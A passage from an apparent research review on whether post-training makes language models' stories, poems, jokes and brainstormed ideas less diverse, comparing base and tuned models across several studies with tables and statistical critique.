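For The New Yorker, the instruction reduced the base model's variance from three times the human level to below it, without any change to the model's weights. For the other two sources, the base model's variance did not exceed the human level even without the instruction. Its share of conflict was also close to the human share for those sources, at 12.2% against 11.2% for Tell Me A Story and 9.7% against 9.9% for StoryStar. Li and colleagues suggest that the base model's extra conflict reflects emotionally charged genres in its web training data, but in that case it should have appeared with all three sources, and only the excess of surprise and curiosity did.

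The high temperature may also have contributed. Base models usually spread their probability over more words, so flattening it further can degrade their text more. Li and colleagues used a single temperature, so their experiment can't show how much the temperature mattered.

The evidence for a loss after SFT is much stronger. The DPO model had lower style variance than both the SFT model and the instructed base model for all three sources. The prompt also can't explain the more even topic jumps, because the instruction moved the base model's CV towards the human value, from 0.093 to 0.100 for The New Yorker. The control left out the chat template, so the change from base to SFT still includes any effect of the template.

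### Other model families

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on three other open models, using only the base and final tuned versions of each. Each table cell shows the base value followed by the tuned value. The first two columns of results are for The New Yorker. Emotional sentences are those labelled conflict, surprise or curiosity.

| Model | Topic-jump CV | Emotional sentences (%) | Style variance, New Yorker | Style variance, Tell Me A Story | Style variance, StoryStar |
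|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.093, 0.086 | 67.6, 38.9 | 0.41, 0.30 | 0.42, 0.51 | 0.82, 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.084, 0.068 | 68.4, 35.3 | 0.39, 0.41 | 0.75, 1.35 | 0.54, 0.66 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.096, 0.095 | 55.1, 32.8 | 0.47, 0.09 | 0.67, 0.29 | 0.63, 0.28 |

Topic jumps became more even and emotional sentences became rarer in all nine combinations of model and source, though some of the changes were tiny. Style variance fell in only five of the nine. On every source, it fell sharply for Gemma and rose for Llama. Peeperkorn and colleagues had likewise found that Llama 3.1 8B lost the least diversity of their five models.

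All three base models had less style variance than the human authors on every source, so they did not repeat the sixfold excess found in Olmo 3. They did not repeat its overshoot on emotion after tuning either. The tuned Qwen, Llama and Gemma models all finished within about two percentage points of the human authors on The New Yorker and stayed above the human authors on the other two sources.

Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, tested 28 models on stories from The New Yorker and Tell Me A Story. At each point in a story, the model wrote its own next sentence, and Sui compared the surprisal of that sentence with that of the author's. Surprisal is the average negative log-probability per token under the model, so less probable sentences score higher. For The New Yorker, the human sentences had 2.15 times the surprisal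 of the model's own with the base version of Olmo 3 32B, and 2.99 times with the tuned version. Most other model families showed a similar increase, but Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small did not.

A model that concentrates its probability on a few continuations assigns high probability to its own sentences, so this ratio is related to variety across repeated samples. The ratio also rises if tuning lowers the probability the model assigns to human prose, and the ratio alone doesn't show which change occurred. The absolute size of the gap is less informative, because most of the original gap came from models scoring their own output. When Sui had Llama 3.1 8B score the sentences of four other tuned models, human text was only 1.02 to 1.16 times as surprising as theirs.

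### Flattening or good editing

Li and colleagues consider an obvious objection to calling these changes a loss. Editors also cut melodrama, smooth erratic transitions and make a style consistent, so if the base model writes long, overwrought sentences, post-training may simply make its writing more disciplined.

Their first answer is that the final model overshoots, becoming so muted that it ends farther from human levels of emotion than the base model was. In percentage points, this is true only of neutral sentences, which went from 15.5 points below the human share to 16.4 above it. Conflict moved closer to the human share, going from 26.7 points above it to 12.3 below. Conflict does fit the claim when measured as a ratio, because it was 2.3 times as common in the base model's text as in human text, and 2.6 times as common in human text as in the final model's. But the other model families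 did not overshoot in this way, so the answer is weak as a general defence.

The second answer is stronger. Post-training moved Olmo 3 away from the style of the New Yorker, which publishes professionally edited fiction. Li and colleagues measured this with maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of embeddings that is near 0 when their distributions match. The distance to the New Yorker authors grew from 0.245 at base to 0.516 at RLVR, while the distance to the Tell Me A Story writers shrank from 0.088 to 0.018 and the distance to the StoryStar writers from 0.024 to 0.018. The base model's New Yorker distance may have looked small because its output varies so widely in style that it overlaps with almost anything. Still, the distance also grew from 0.406 at SFT to 0.532 at DPO, a comparison that doesn't involve the base model.

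The editing objection also does little to explain why the five continuations of one opening sound more alike, since good editing can improve each draft without making the drafts similar. However, some narrowing would follow if the styles that disappeared were bad, and Li and colleagues have no quality ratings that would rule this out.

### The missing reader test

No readers judged the continuations, and Li and colleagues make no claim about their quality. The closest evidence on quality is a small test in a related experiment. In *Spoiler Alert*, Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured tension within stories from the same three sources and from ten leading language models. After each sentence, one model guessed the ending 100 times and another judged how many guesses were wrong. On average, 76.5% of guesses were wrong for New Yorker stories and 63.0% for the language models' stories. In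 the last fifth of the story, the figures were 60.7% and 21.5%.

Five annotators then rated six model-written stories for tension. They agreed closely with one another, and their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the automatic measure. With only six stories, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

The low tension also depended partly on the prompt. When Sui and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 first write a detailed plan modelled on a published story, its share of wrong guesses rose from 60.6% to 74.9%, almost the New Yorker level. They did not test base models, so the experiment can't show whether post-training lowered the tension.

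## What current chatbots write when asked for a story

The two story experiments covered so far gave every model part of a human story to continue. Chatbot users usually provide much less, often just a premise or a bare request for a story. Three studies of stories written from such prompts found far more repetition than in stories by people. All three tested only tuned models, so they can show that current chatbots write a narrow range of stories, but not that tuning caused this.

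### Eleven words in 20,000 stories

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) tested four models with five requests that specify almost nothing, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story". The models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Olmo family. They sent each request 1,000 times to each model, and the resulting 20,000 stories average about 640 words.

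A fifth model then extracted the first names, settings and professions from each story. Hamilton and Mimno kept the words that at least half of the models used, and looked for the point at which adding further words stopped covering many more stories. That left 11 words:

- the names Elias, Mara and Elara
- the setting "lighthouse"
- the professions keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor.

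At least one of them appears in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" is in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and "Elias" in 26.5%. Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

Some of this coverage is built in, because Hamilton and Mimno chose the words for being common in these stories. Their comparison with human writing is more informative. Of 272,600 human stories from the Reddit dataset, which are about as long as the models' stories, 0.09% contain "lighthouse" and 0.02% contain "Elias". The Reddit writers were responding to specific premises, which explains some of the variety in their settings. A closer comparison would ask many people simply to write a story, though it is hard to believe that half of them would pick a lighthouse.

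*Cornell study finds AI stories repeatedly return to lighthouses and Elias* (2026) quotes Hamilton as saying that the models "all tend to write the exact same one". The counts for each model, shown in the table as occurrences per million words, support a weaker claim.

| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-Mini | Olmo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
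| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |
| keeper | 4,185 | 1,777 | 899 | 714 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |

Gemini, GPT and Olmo each use one name especially often, and Claude rarely uses any of the three. Lighthouses recur across the models' stories, but names mostly repeat within a single model's stories.

Bare requests are an extreme case, since the model has to invent everything. Hamilton and Mimno mention similar behaviour with more complex prompts but give no figures. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) gives figures, but only for names. In that study, 20 models were told to build a story around five given pictograms in a fixed order. On average, more than a fifth of a model's named characters still had the same name.

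### Searching the training data for Elias

Hamilton and Mimno tested whether the models use these words because they are common in the training data. They counted the words in 2,700 English novels published between 2007 and 2021, and in the fiction in Olmo 3's public training data, which they identified by training a classifier. The table again gives occurrences per million words.

| Word | Published novels | Fiction in base training | Stories in post-training | The four models' stories |
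|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 2,428 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 5,200 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 1,221 |
| mayor | 28 | 16.1 | 27.4 | 198 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 3,005 |

"Elias" appears about 900 times as often in the models' stories as in the novels. The three names are more common in the post-training stories than in the novels, but still far less common than in the models' stories.

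Hamilton and Mimno found 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's post-training data. Of these, 3,053 (about 3.9%) contain one of the 11 words, and the share rises with each stage of training.

| Stage | Stories | Share with one of the 11 words |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

The higher shares at the later stages make preference data a plausible cause, but the SFT data contains more than twice as many of these stories as the other two stages combined. Hamilton and Mimno also counted only the preferred answer in each DPO pair. If the rejected stories mention lighthouses just as often, the pairs would have done little to train the model to favour lighthouses. Counting the rejected stories would be an easy next step.

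Frequency alone can't account for the effect. A model that reproduced its post-training stories in proportion would use one of the 11 words about 4% of the time, or 11% if it copied only the last stage. The four models do so 88% of the time. Frequency does predict which name Olmo prefers. Elara is the most common of the three in its post-training stories, followed by Elias and then Mara, and the order is the same in Olmo's own stories. But frequency doesn't predict Olmo's preferences among the other words. "Mayor" is nearly three times as common as "lighthouse" in the post-training stories, but "lighthouse" is seven times as common as "mayor" in Olmo's own.

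Preference tuning could, in theory, turn a small minority of stories into a large majority. If training maximizes reward minus a penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting model, the best solution multiplies the starting probability of each story by an exponential factor:

```
p_tuned(story) ∝ p_start(story) × exp( reward(story) / β )
```

If 4% of the starting model's stories contain one of the 11 words, and these stories receive a reward 5β higher than the rest, their odds are multiplied by exp(5), or about 148. Their share becomes (0.04 × 148) / (0.04 × 148 + 0.96), or 86%. If β is small, a slight preference for such stories would produce this increase. Nobody has measured the rewards, so this calculation shows only that the mechanism could produce an effect of the observed size.

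Hamilton and Mimno speculate that the preference is for safety. Much of the fiction in Olmo's post-training data is fan fiction about copyrighted characters, and some of it has adult content. If tuning steers the model away from both, it may be left with gentle tales like the one about a lighthouse keeper. They leave this for future work.

The 4% figure may also be low simply because most of the 78,958 stories probably answer specific requests, such as one for a scene with a particular cartoon character. The share of lighthouse stories could be much higher among answers to open requests like "Write a story". Hamilton and Mimno found lighthouse stories concentrated among generic fiction, although they didn't dominate any topic there. The researchers did not break the stories down by how open the request was.

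It is harder to trace how the lighthouse spread across developers, because the data behind the other three models is private. One route is training on text from other companies' chatbots, which may pass on their habits. For example, about three quarters of Olmo's post-training stories come from data derived from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Four models with the same habit are therefore not necessarily four independent cases.

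### Plot elements that recur

Word counts don't show whether two lighthouse stories have the same plot. Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, studied plots directly. Their opening example is Franz Kafka's very short story "Give It Up!", in which a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way, and the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away laughing. Xu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 continue the story 100 times from the man's question. Every time, the policeman gave directions or walked him to the station. He recommended the second left in 50 of the continuations and the second right in 18, and 16 mentioned a bakery.

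To measure this kind of repetition, Xu and colleagues cut a story into short segments of 30 or 50 words. After each segment, the model writes 20 new continuations from that point. GPT-4 then checks whether each continuation contains a plot element like the one in a later segment of the original, ignoring names and other details. The share that do is the echo rate p. A segment's Sui Generis score (Latin for "of its own kind") averages the negative logarithm of its echo rates:

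```
SG(i) = Σ λ^j × ( −ln p(i, j) ) / Σ λ^j,   summed over j = 1 … i − 1
```

Here p(i, j) is the echo rate of segment i in continuations written after segment j, and λ is 0.9. The weights shrink as j grows, so a plot element counts more against a story if the model produces it from a short opening.

The score is 0.69 if half of the continuations contain the element at every cut, and 3.00 if one in twenty does. The logarithm of zero is undefined, and the scores in the study go up to 13.82, the value for an echo rate of one in a million. Going from one echo in twenty to none therefore adds almost 11 points, so a story's average depends heavily on how many of its segments were never echoed.

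Xu and colleagues scored 50 Reddit stories, 50 Wikipedia summaries of television episodes, and the stories that GPT-4 and the tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 wrote from the same starting points. The human stories scored significantly higher in every comparison, and the gap with Llama 3 was more than 6 points.

Xu and colleagues score both human and model stories against the model's continuations, so a human plot scores high for being unlike what the model writes, even if every human author would have chosen it. The gap therefore doesn't directly measure whether human stories are more varied than model stories. A further test on 40 prompts partly addresses this problem. When Llama 3's stories were scored against GPT-4's continuations, the scores rose by only 0.6 points on the summaries and 1.6 on the Reddit stories. So stories by another company's model, unlike those by people, still contained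 mostly what GPT-4 would have written.

On 20 pairs of segments, the automatic check for shared plot elements had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the average of four human judges, compared with 0.50 for embedding similarity and 0.23 for n-gram diversity. The sample is small and the judges agreed only fairly well with each other, but the result fits the earlier evidence that embeddings of whole texts capture plot poorly. Four readers also rated how surprising each segment was in nine of Llama 3's stories, and their average ratings correlated at 0.55 with the Sui Generis score.

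Prompts that led people to write high-scoring stories tended to do the same for GPT-4, with a correlation of 0.48. Stories written in response to "Write a story" may therefore be similar partly because the request gives no premise. A user who supplies an unusual premise should get less predictable stories.

### Which stories people find most alike

Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared whole plots and included much stronger models. They took 44 prompts from the same Reddit forum, each with two popular human stories of 200 to 300 words. The stories in each pair were posted within 15 minutes of each other, so neither author was likely to have borrowed from the other. Ten models wrote two stories per prompt. Four were leading models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5), three were mid-sized open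 models, and three were post-training checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B.

The judging follows the format of Hatzel and colleagues' plot-similarity competition, in which a judge picks which of two stories is closer in plot to a reference story. All three stories answer the same prompt. Two people, one in India and one in Nigeria, judged each of 100 triplets, and they agreed on 86% of them.

| Reference story by | Candidates | Triplets | Judged closer |
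|---|---|---|---|
| A model | Same model, human | 7 | Same model, 100% |
| A model | Different model, human | 28 | Different model, 91.1% |
| A model | Same model, different model | 18 | Same model, 88.9% |
| A human | Model, another human | 11 | Model, 72.7% |

The second row is a fairer test than the first because it compares different models with different people. The fourth row is the most surprising, since it suggests that a person's story is usually closer to a model's than to another person's. It is weak evidence on its own, because the result held in only 8 of 11 triplets, and coin flips would give a split at least that uneven about 23% of the time.

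Automatic judging supports this finding on a larger scale. Thennal and Hatzel had GPT-5 summarise each story's theme, events and outcome, then compared embeddings of the summaries. This method agreed with the human judges 82% of the time. In only 30.8% of 53,240 triplets was the second human story closer to the first than a model's story was. For most models, the corresponding figure for a second story by the same model was between 80% and 90%. When the reference was a model's story, a human candidate was closer to it than a model candidate in 9% to 17% of cases. But all the figures for human pairs rest on the same 44 pairs of stories, so the large number of triplets makes them look more precise than they are.

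The odd result for human references can arise if model stories cluster in the middle of the human ones. If four human stories sit at the corners of a square with sides of length 2, and the model stories cluster at its centre, each human story is 1.41 from the centre but 2 from the nearest other human story. The model stories are then the closest match for every human story, although they have almost no variety. Thennal and Hatzel interpret the leading models as converging on a generic middle in this way. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026) compared characters in stories by people and by eight models, and may describe part of that middle. It found that the models tended to "play it safe" and tie up loose ends.

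The small Olmo models don't fit this pattern. A separate comparison covered only those checkpoints and people, and kept only GPT-5's most confident judgments. Human stories were as similar to each other as they were to Olmo's. Thennal and Hatzel suggest that Olmo's stories were unlike human ones but still similar to each other.

### Asking for something different

Thennal and Hatzel also tested whether changing the sampling settings of the three Olmo checkpoints would help. When they raised the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0, the SFT checkpoint's own second story was the closer one 76.9% of the time, down from 99.2%. The rate hardly changed for the DPO and reinforcement-learning checkpoints. Changing top-P, a setting that excludes the least probable tokens, had no consistent effect on any of the three.

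For negative prompting, the models took turns, and each saw all the earlier stories for the prompt, including those by the other models in its group. Each had to write a story as different from these as possible. The models repeated themselves less, but their stories remained much closer to each other than to human stories. The prompting may still have moved all the models' plots apart. The judge only picks the closer of two stories, so the outcome wouldn't change as long as the human stories were even farther away.

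More specific instructions can make character names more varied. In the experiment by Mozo Quesada and colleagues, the chance that two of a model's characters shared a name was 7.3%. A general request to avoid clichéd names did not lower it. Forbidding the model's 20 most common names cut it to about 1.6%, although other names then became common, such as Hemlock in stories by Google's Gemma 3. But the ban also reduced the share of names in the English stories that appear in US birth records from 52% to 20%. The best method lowered the chance of a shared name to 0.4% by having the model propose several sets of names while a program kept count of those already used. These results do not show that the plots became more varied.

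### What a base model would add

Thennal D K and Hatzel come closest to testing the effect of tuning. They tried the base version of Olmo 3 7B but left it out because its stories were incoherent and kept breaking the word limit. Among the three tuned checkpoints, SFT repeated its own plots least. Its second story was the closer one in 62.6% of cases, the lowest figure of the ten models. Both later checkpoints were more repetitive. This agrees with the drop in diversity at DPO that Peeperkorn and colleagues and Li and colleagues found in wording and style, and extends it to plot. But the measure is relative, so the SFT figure also depends on how close the other models' stories were.

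Hamilton and Mimno have only indirect evidence about the base model. Lighthouses are rare in the fiction in Olmo 3's base training data, so a base model that wrote about subjects as often as that fiction does would seldom write about one. However, the stories that follow a line like "Write a story" on the web may be a much narrower set. Repeating the experiment with Olmo 3's base model would settle the question, if a prompt could reliably get it to write a story.

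## Short poems judged for originality by readers

Thennal D K and Hatzel dropped their base model because it could not keep a story coherent, but a four-line poem is much easier to finish. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) used such poems, along with tests on random numbers and games, to compare the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model with two tuned versions. These were Meta's own Llama-Instruct and Tulu 3, which was trained with SFT, DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning. Unlike either of the base-versus-tuned story experiments, the study also asked people to judge the poems.

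### Twelve contests

West and Potts took five random four-line poems from each model on each of four topics (coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones), which made 15 poems per topic. Crowd workers saw two poems at a time and picked the more original one. In separate tasks, workers picked the more pleasant poem or the one they preferred. Each of the twelve combinations of topic and question had 60 comparisons, for 720 in total.

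To turn paired choices into a ranking, West and Potts used a variant of the Bradley-Terry model. The basic model gives each poem a strength s and assumes that

```
P(poem i beats poem j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)
```

A poem of strength 3 should beat a poem of strength 1 three times in four. A program finds the strengths that make the workers' choices most probable, then sorts the poems by strength. The method can rank two poems that were never compared directly by using their results against the same other poems. This is necessary because 15 poems form 105 pairs and each contest had only 60 comparisons.

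Each poem appeared in about eight comparisons, so the individual ranks are noisy. Even if all 15 poems were equally good, at least one would usually win six or more of its eight comparisons by chance. The table shows which model wrote the top poem in each contest.

| Model | Originality | Pleasantness | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-Instruct | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tulu 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

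The base model's winning coffee poem is about brain chemistry and ends with "Kicked inside my synapses; wake up brain!" The most pleasant coffee poem opens with "Rich aroma fills the air".

Readers mostly didn't like the base model's poems, which had a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15, where 8 is the middle. Across all the poems, preference had an average rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and -0.08 with originality. With four sets of 15 poems, chance would typically move such an average by about 0.13 in either direction. So the link with pleasantness is probably real, but the -0.08 is no evidence that readers dislike originality.

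### What four wins can show

If the three models had equal chances, the base model would have a 1 in 81 chance of winning all four originality contests. The chance that any one of the three would win all four is 1 in 27, but West and Potts had reason to expect that it would be the base model. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, though four everyday topics are a narrow basis for a claim about poetry. The other columns are weaker evidence. A model with equal chances would win none of four contests about 20% of the time, and one preference win is close to the expected 1.3.

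A contest also counts only the best poem. West and Potts chose this format because people tend to judge art by its best examples, but it favours a model whose poems vary more in originality. Suppose the three models' originality scores are normally distributed with the same average, but one model's scores spread twice as widely. With five poems each, that model would have the top poem about 70% of the time and would win all four contests about a quarter of the time. The base model may therefore be more original on average, or only more variable. Its median rank for originality would help distinguish these possibilities, but West and Potts report a median only for preference.

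The tuned and base models also received different prompts. The tuned models received their chat templates, and Llama-Instruct also received a message calling it an expert at following instructions. The base model received plain text, sometimes with slightly different wording. In the story experiments, the template alone reduced diversity, so it may account for part of the difference between the models here.

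### Originality of a poem and variety of a set

Originality, like novelty, is a different quantity from diversity, but a simple calculation shows how the two are connected. Treat a poem's originality as its surprisal for a reader, −ln q, where q is the probability that the reader would give to that kind of poem. If the model writes each kind with probability p, the average surprisal splits into two parts:

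```
−Σ p ln q  =  −Σ p ln p  +  Σ p ln(p/q)
```

The first part is the entropy of the model's output, the logarithm of the effective number of kinds of poem it writes. The second is the distance between the model's mix of kinds and the mix the reader expects. Suppose a reader expects a conventional coffee poem with probability 0.7 and three unusual kinds with probability 0.1 each.

| What the model writes | Effective number of kinds | Average surprisal |
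|---|---|---|
| Only the conventional kind | 1 | 0.36 |
| All four kinds equally | 4 | 1.82 |
| Only one unusual kind | 1 | 2.30 |

A model that tuning moves from four kinds to the conventional one loses both variety and originality. A model that settles on one unusual kind loses all its variety and becomes more original. (Nonsense would also score high, so surprisal can only be part of what readers mean by originality.)

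West and Potts print all the contest poems on coffee and sleep, and in these the two quantities went together. All five of Llama-Instruct's coffee poems contain the words "Lifting fog". Three share the opening line about a rich aroma, and the other two both open with "Steaming cup, aromatic delight". All five of its sleep poems begin with "Softly". Of Tulu 3's ten poems, seven begin with "In". The base model's ten poems have ten different openings. (The main text credits one of the "Lifting fog" poems to Tulu 3, but the appendix gives it to Llama-Instruct, which fits the wording better.)

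This sameness may have helped the base model win, because a worker who has already read several poems about rich aromas is likely to find one about adenosine original.

### Why preference data might favour familiar poems

*Verbalized Sampling* (2025) offers a mechanism that could connect readers' preferences to the loss of variety. It analyses 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had scored as equally correct. The raters tended to give a higher overall score to the answer that a base model found more probable. If the reward contains such a bonus for typical text, with weight α, then the best solution for preference tuning becomes

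```
p_tuned ∝ p_base^γ × exp( r / β ),   where γ = 1 + α/β
```

Here r is the true quality of the answer and β is again the strength of the drift penalty. If the base model gives two equally good poems probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and γ is 6, the tuned model gives them 0.92 and 0.08. A slight preference for familiar answers can therefore remove most of the variety among equally good ones, which are common in poetry. But the rated answers were not poems, so the size of this effect for poetry is unknown.

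### Repeated poems from base and tuned models

*Verbalized Sampling* also directly measures set diversity for the same base model and the Tulu 3 line. The models continued poems from a given opening, and the score is the mean pairwise embedding distance as a percentage. It was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, so each stage roughly halved it. DPO caused most of the loss in the story experiments with several checkpoints, but here SFT caused the larger drop in percentage points. Some of the base model's score may come from text that went off topic, which can't be ruled out because the comparison across stages has no matching quality scores.

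Prompting the DPO model for several poems at once, with a probability for each, recovered some of the lost variety and raised the score to about 30%.

In *Cultural Collapse*, Heuser (2025) compared how often base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 rhyme. Each model completed published poems from their first five lines, and Heuser removed completions that closely matched the original. For poems by postwar poets, about 60% of the tuned model's completions rhymed, compared with 10% of the base model's. Only 4% of the postwar poems in Heuser's historical sample rhyme.

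This result shows that the tuned model is more conventional, but not that it is less varied. On rhyme alone, the tuned model is more varied than the base model. Two random completions from the tuned model would either both rhyme or both not rhyme 52% of the time, compared with 82% (0.1² + 0.9²) for the base model.

The evidence comparing base and tuned models on poetry is thin. It consists of these three comparisons, all using Llama 3.1 and two using the same Tulu 3 line. Only West and Potts had readers compare base and tuned poems, and they used 60 poems, 20 of them from the base model. Llama 3.1 was not the worst case in the story experiments, but these results don't show that other model families would behave the same way.

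### Default forms and stock words

There is far more evidence that tuned models write similar poems, but it doesn't include base models, so it can't show whether tuning is the cause. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?*, Walsh, Preus and Gronski (2024) collected 5,760 poems from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 24 forms and about 40 subjects. Four-line stanzas made up 67% of GPT-3.5's stanzas and 60% of GPT-4's, compared with 17% in a sample of human poems. About 90% of the models' poems contained a rhyme, compared with 65% of the human poems. "In" was the word that most distinguished the models' openings from human ones, and most of Tulu 3's printed poems also begin with it.

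Heuser told nine tuned models not to rhyme, for example by asking for free verse, and on average 53% of their poems still rhymed.

Newer models have their own stock phrases. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) generated 1.1 million poems with 16 tuned open models, covering 15 forms and 248 topics. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and Mistral AI's Ministral models opened 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". Each model wrote only one poem per prompt, so these figures measure similarity across different prompts. Poems written in response to the same prompt could well be more alike.

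Matthews and Hamilton argue that the models can do better than their usual output suggests. Even the model weakest at rhyming used 3,794 different rhyming words. But the most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of all rhymes, depending on the model, compared with 12% in a human collection. This comparison probably overstates the difference, because the human collection has only 1,442 poems. As a collection grows, most of the new pairs are rare, so the top 1% includes more of the common ones.

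### The same jokes since 2023

For *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) collected 1,008 jokes from an early version of ChatGPT. Only 25 different jokes made up about 90% of them, and the four most common made up half. All 25 were existing jokes that an internet search could find. One of them, that scientists don't trust atoms because they make up everything, appeared 119 times.

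Several generations of models have produced the atoms joke. *Verbalized Sampling* prints five answers to a request for a joke about drinking, and all five are versions of the atoms joke set in a bar. All five requests for a joke about cars produced the same pun about a fork in the road. *Persona Generators* (2026) reports that jokes from ordinary prompts still cluster around a few subjects, including atoms and skeletons.

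Models may lose diversity even without preference tuning. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) prints ten answers from a model after ordinary SFT. Four are the same joke about a chicken at a séance, and three are the same joke about atoms. The example may be an extreme case, because the paper uses it to promote a different training method.

People notice the repetition. In *Verbalized Sampling*, raters scored pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Jokes from separate requests averaged 1.83 and poems 1.90. Asking for several in one reply raised the score to 2.93 for jokes but only 2.07 for poems. The model has its earlier jokes in context when it writes several in one reply, and avoiding an old punchline is presumably easier than changing a style.

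### Poetry systems without preference tuning

If preference tuning were the only cause of sameness, systems without it would write poems as varied as those of human poets. In *Evaluating Diversity in Automatic Poetry Generation*, Chen, Gröner and colleagues (2024) trained 36 models on English or German quatrains by human poets. They drew 1,000 quatrains from each model, measured how similar each quatrain was to its closest match in the same sample, and averaged the results. A lower average means more variety.

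No model matched the human poets, who averaged 0.482 in English. Versions of GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two older model families without preference tuning, scored between 0.574 and 0.622. Structured Adversary, a small system built for poetry, came closest at 0.496, but its varied poems were poorly written. In 15 comparisons of four English quatrains, the evaluator chose one of its quatrains as the worst 11 times.

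So preference tuning is not the only possible cause of such a gap. In these systems, it could come from imperfect learning, the training on poems, or the sampling settings, which Chen and colleagues took from a Llama 2 chat demo. Fewer than 15% of the human quatrains had no rhyme. Most of these systems rhymed too little by comparison, whereas the tuned chatbots rhyme too much.

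## Ideas for products, customers and essays

Companies use language models to brainstorm slogans, products and imaginary customers. Ideas are shorter than stories and easier to count, so brainstorming should be a good task for comparing a base model with its tuned version, but such comparisons seem to be rare. The two main ones date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now several generations old.

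### What a brainstorming study counts

The most obvious measure is the number of distinct ideas, but researchers first have to decide when two suggestions are the same idea. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (Azad and Baten, 2026) used a dataset in which 109 people suggested new uses for everyday objects. The 604 suggestions for a shoe contain 532 different wordings, but presumably far fewer ideas, because suggestions like "a doorstop" and "something to hold the door open" mean the same thing. Researchers therefore often group rephrasings before counting.

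A count does not measure how different the ideas are. A doorstop and a hamster bed (both answers from the collection) differ more than a doorstop and a paperweight. Researchers usually measure this difference with embeddings, as they do for stories.

Rarity depends on how many people in a reference group had the same idea. If 30 out of 100 people suggest a doorstop and one suggests a hamster bed, the hamster bed counts as more original. Like novelty, rarity is separate from diversity.

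In the Alternate Uses Task, people list uses for an object such as a shoe. It is a psychological test of divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. In the Divergent Association Task, people list ten nouns that are as unlike each other as possible. A list that starts with "volcano, spoon, jury, moss" would score higher than one that starts with "cat, dog, horse, sheep".

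The score on the Divergent Association Task is the average distance between the words in one list, so a model could give the same ten unrelated words every time and still score well. Models do repeat themselves to some extent. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which "ocean" appeared in more than 90% of the models' answers.

### A hundred invented customers

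Mohammadi (2024), in *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, had the base and tuned chat versions of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 invent 100 customers each. The models gave every customer a name, age, gender, nationality, ethnicity and personality type. They also wrote a review in each customer's voice of an imaginary coffee machine that connects to a smartwatch and keeps the coffee warm while its owner is away.

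| | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality types (of 16) | 16 | 6 |
| Ages | Under 10 to nearly 70 | 28 to 35 |
| Nationalities | Many | 3 |
| Gender | About 80% male | Almost all female |
| Clusters of review sentences | 14 | 6 |
| Average review length, in characters | 109 | 457 |

Many of the customers the chat model invented were 32 years old, and the names Emily and Samantha recurred. Nearly all loved the coffee machine, and the sentence "this machine is a game changer" appeared word for word in more than one review. The base model's reviews ranged from clearly negative to enthusiastic.

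Some of the base model's variety isn't useful. Few children under ten buy coffee machines, but including them as customers still widens the spread of ages. Such errors can't explain the whole gap, though, because real customers include people over 35.

The figures of 14 and 6 come from a clustering method that sorts sentence embeddings into a chosen number of groups. The chat model wrote about four times as much text per review, which left more room for variety and makes its lower count more striking. But the count is a fragile measure, because embeddings that don't form distinct groups have no natural number of clusters, and a cluster is not the same as an idea. The repeated sentences and the narrow range of ages are better evidence of a loss of variety.

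Mohammadi also ran two tests in which both models continued the same plain text. In the first, each model wrote 200 completions of "Grace Hopper was" (Hopper was a computing pioneer). The average cosine similarity between completions was 0.16 for the base model and 0.35 for the chat model. Mohammadi describes this as a semantic result, but the method compares weighted word counts, so it mainly measures lexical diversity. On a map of embeddings, the chat model's completions formed four separate groups, while the base model's were scattered.

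Mohammadi then took one of the chat model's standard biographies and changed a "was" to "was not". The chat model completed the altered sentence and then returned to one of its usual versions of the biography.

For the second test, the models wrote 100 continuations of a sentence about Steve, the chief executive of a startup. At each step, Mohammadi computed the entropy of the five most probable next tokens:

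```
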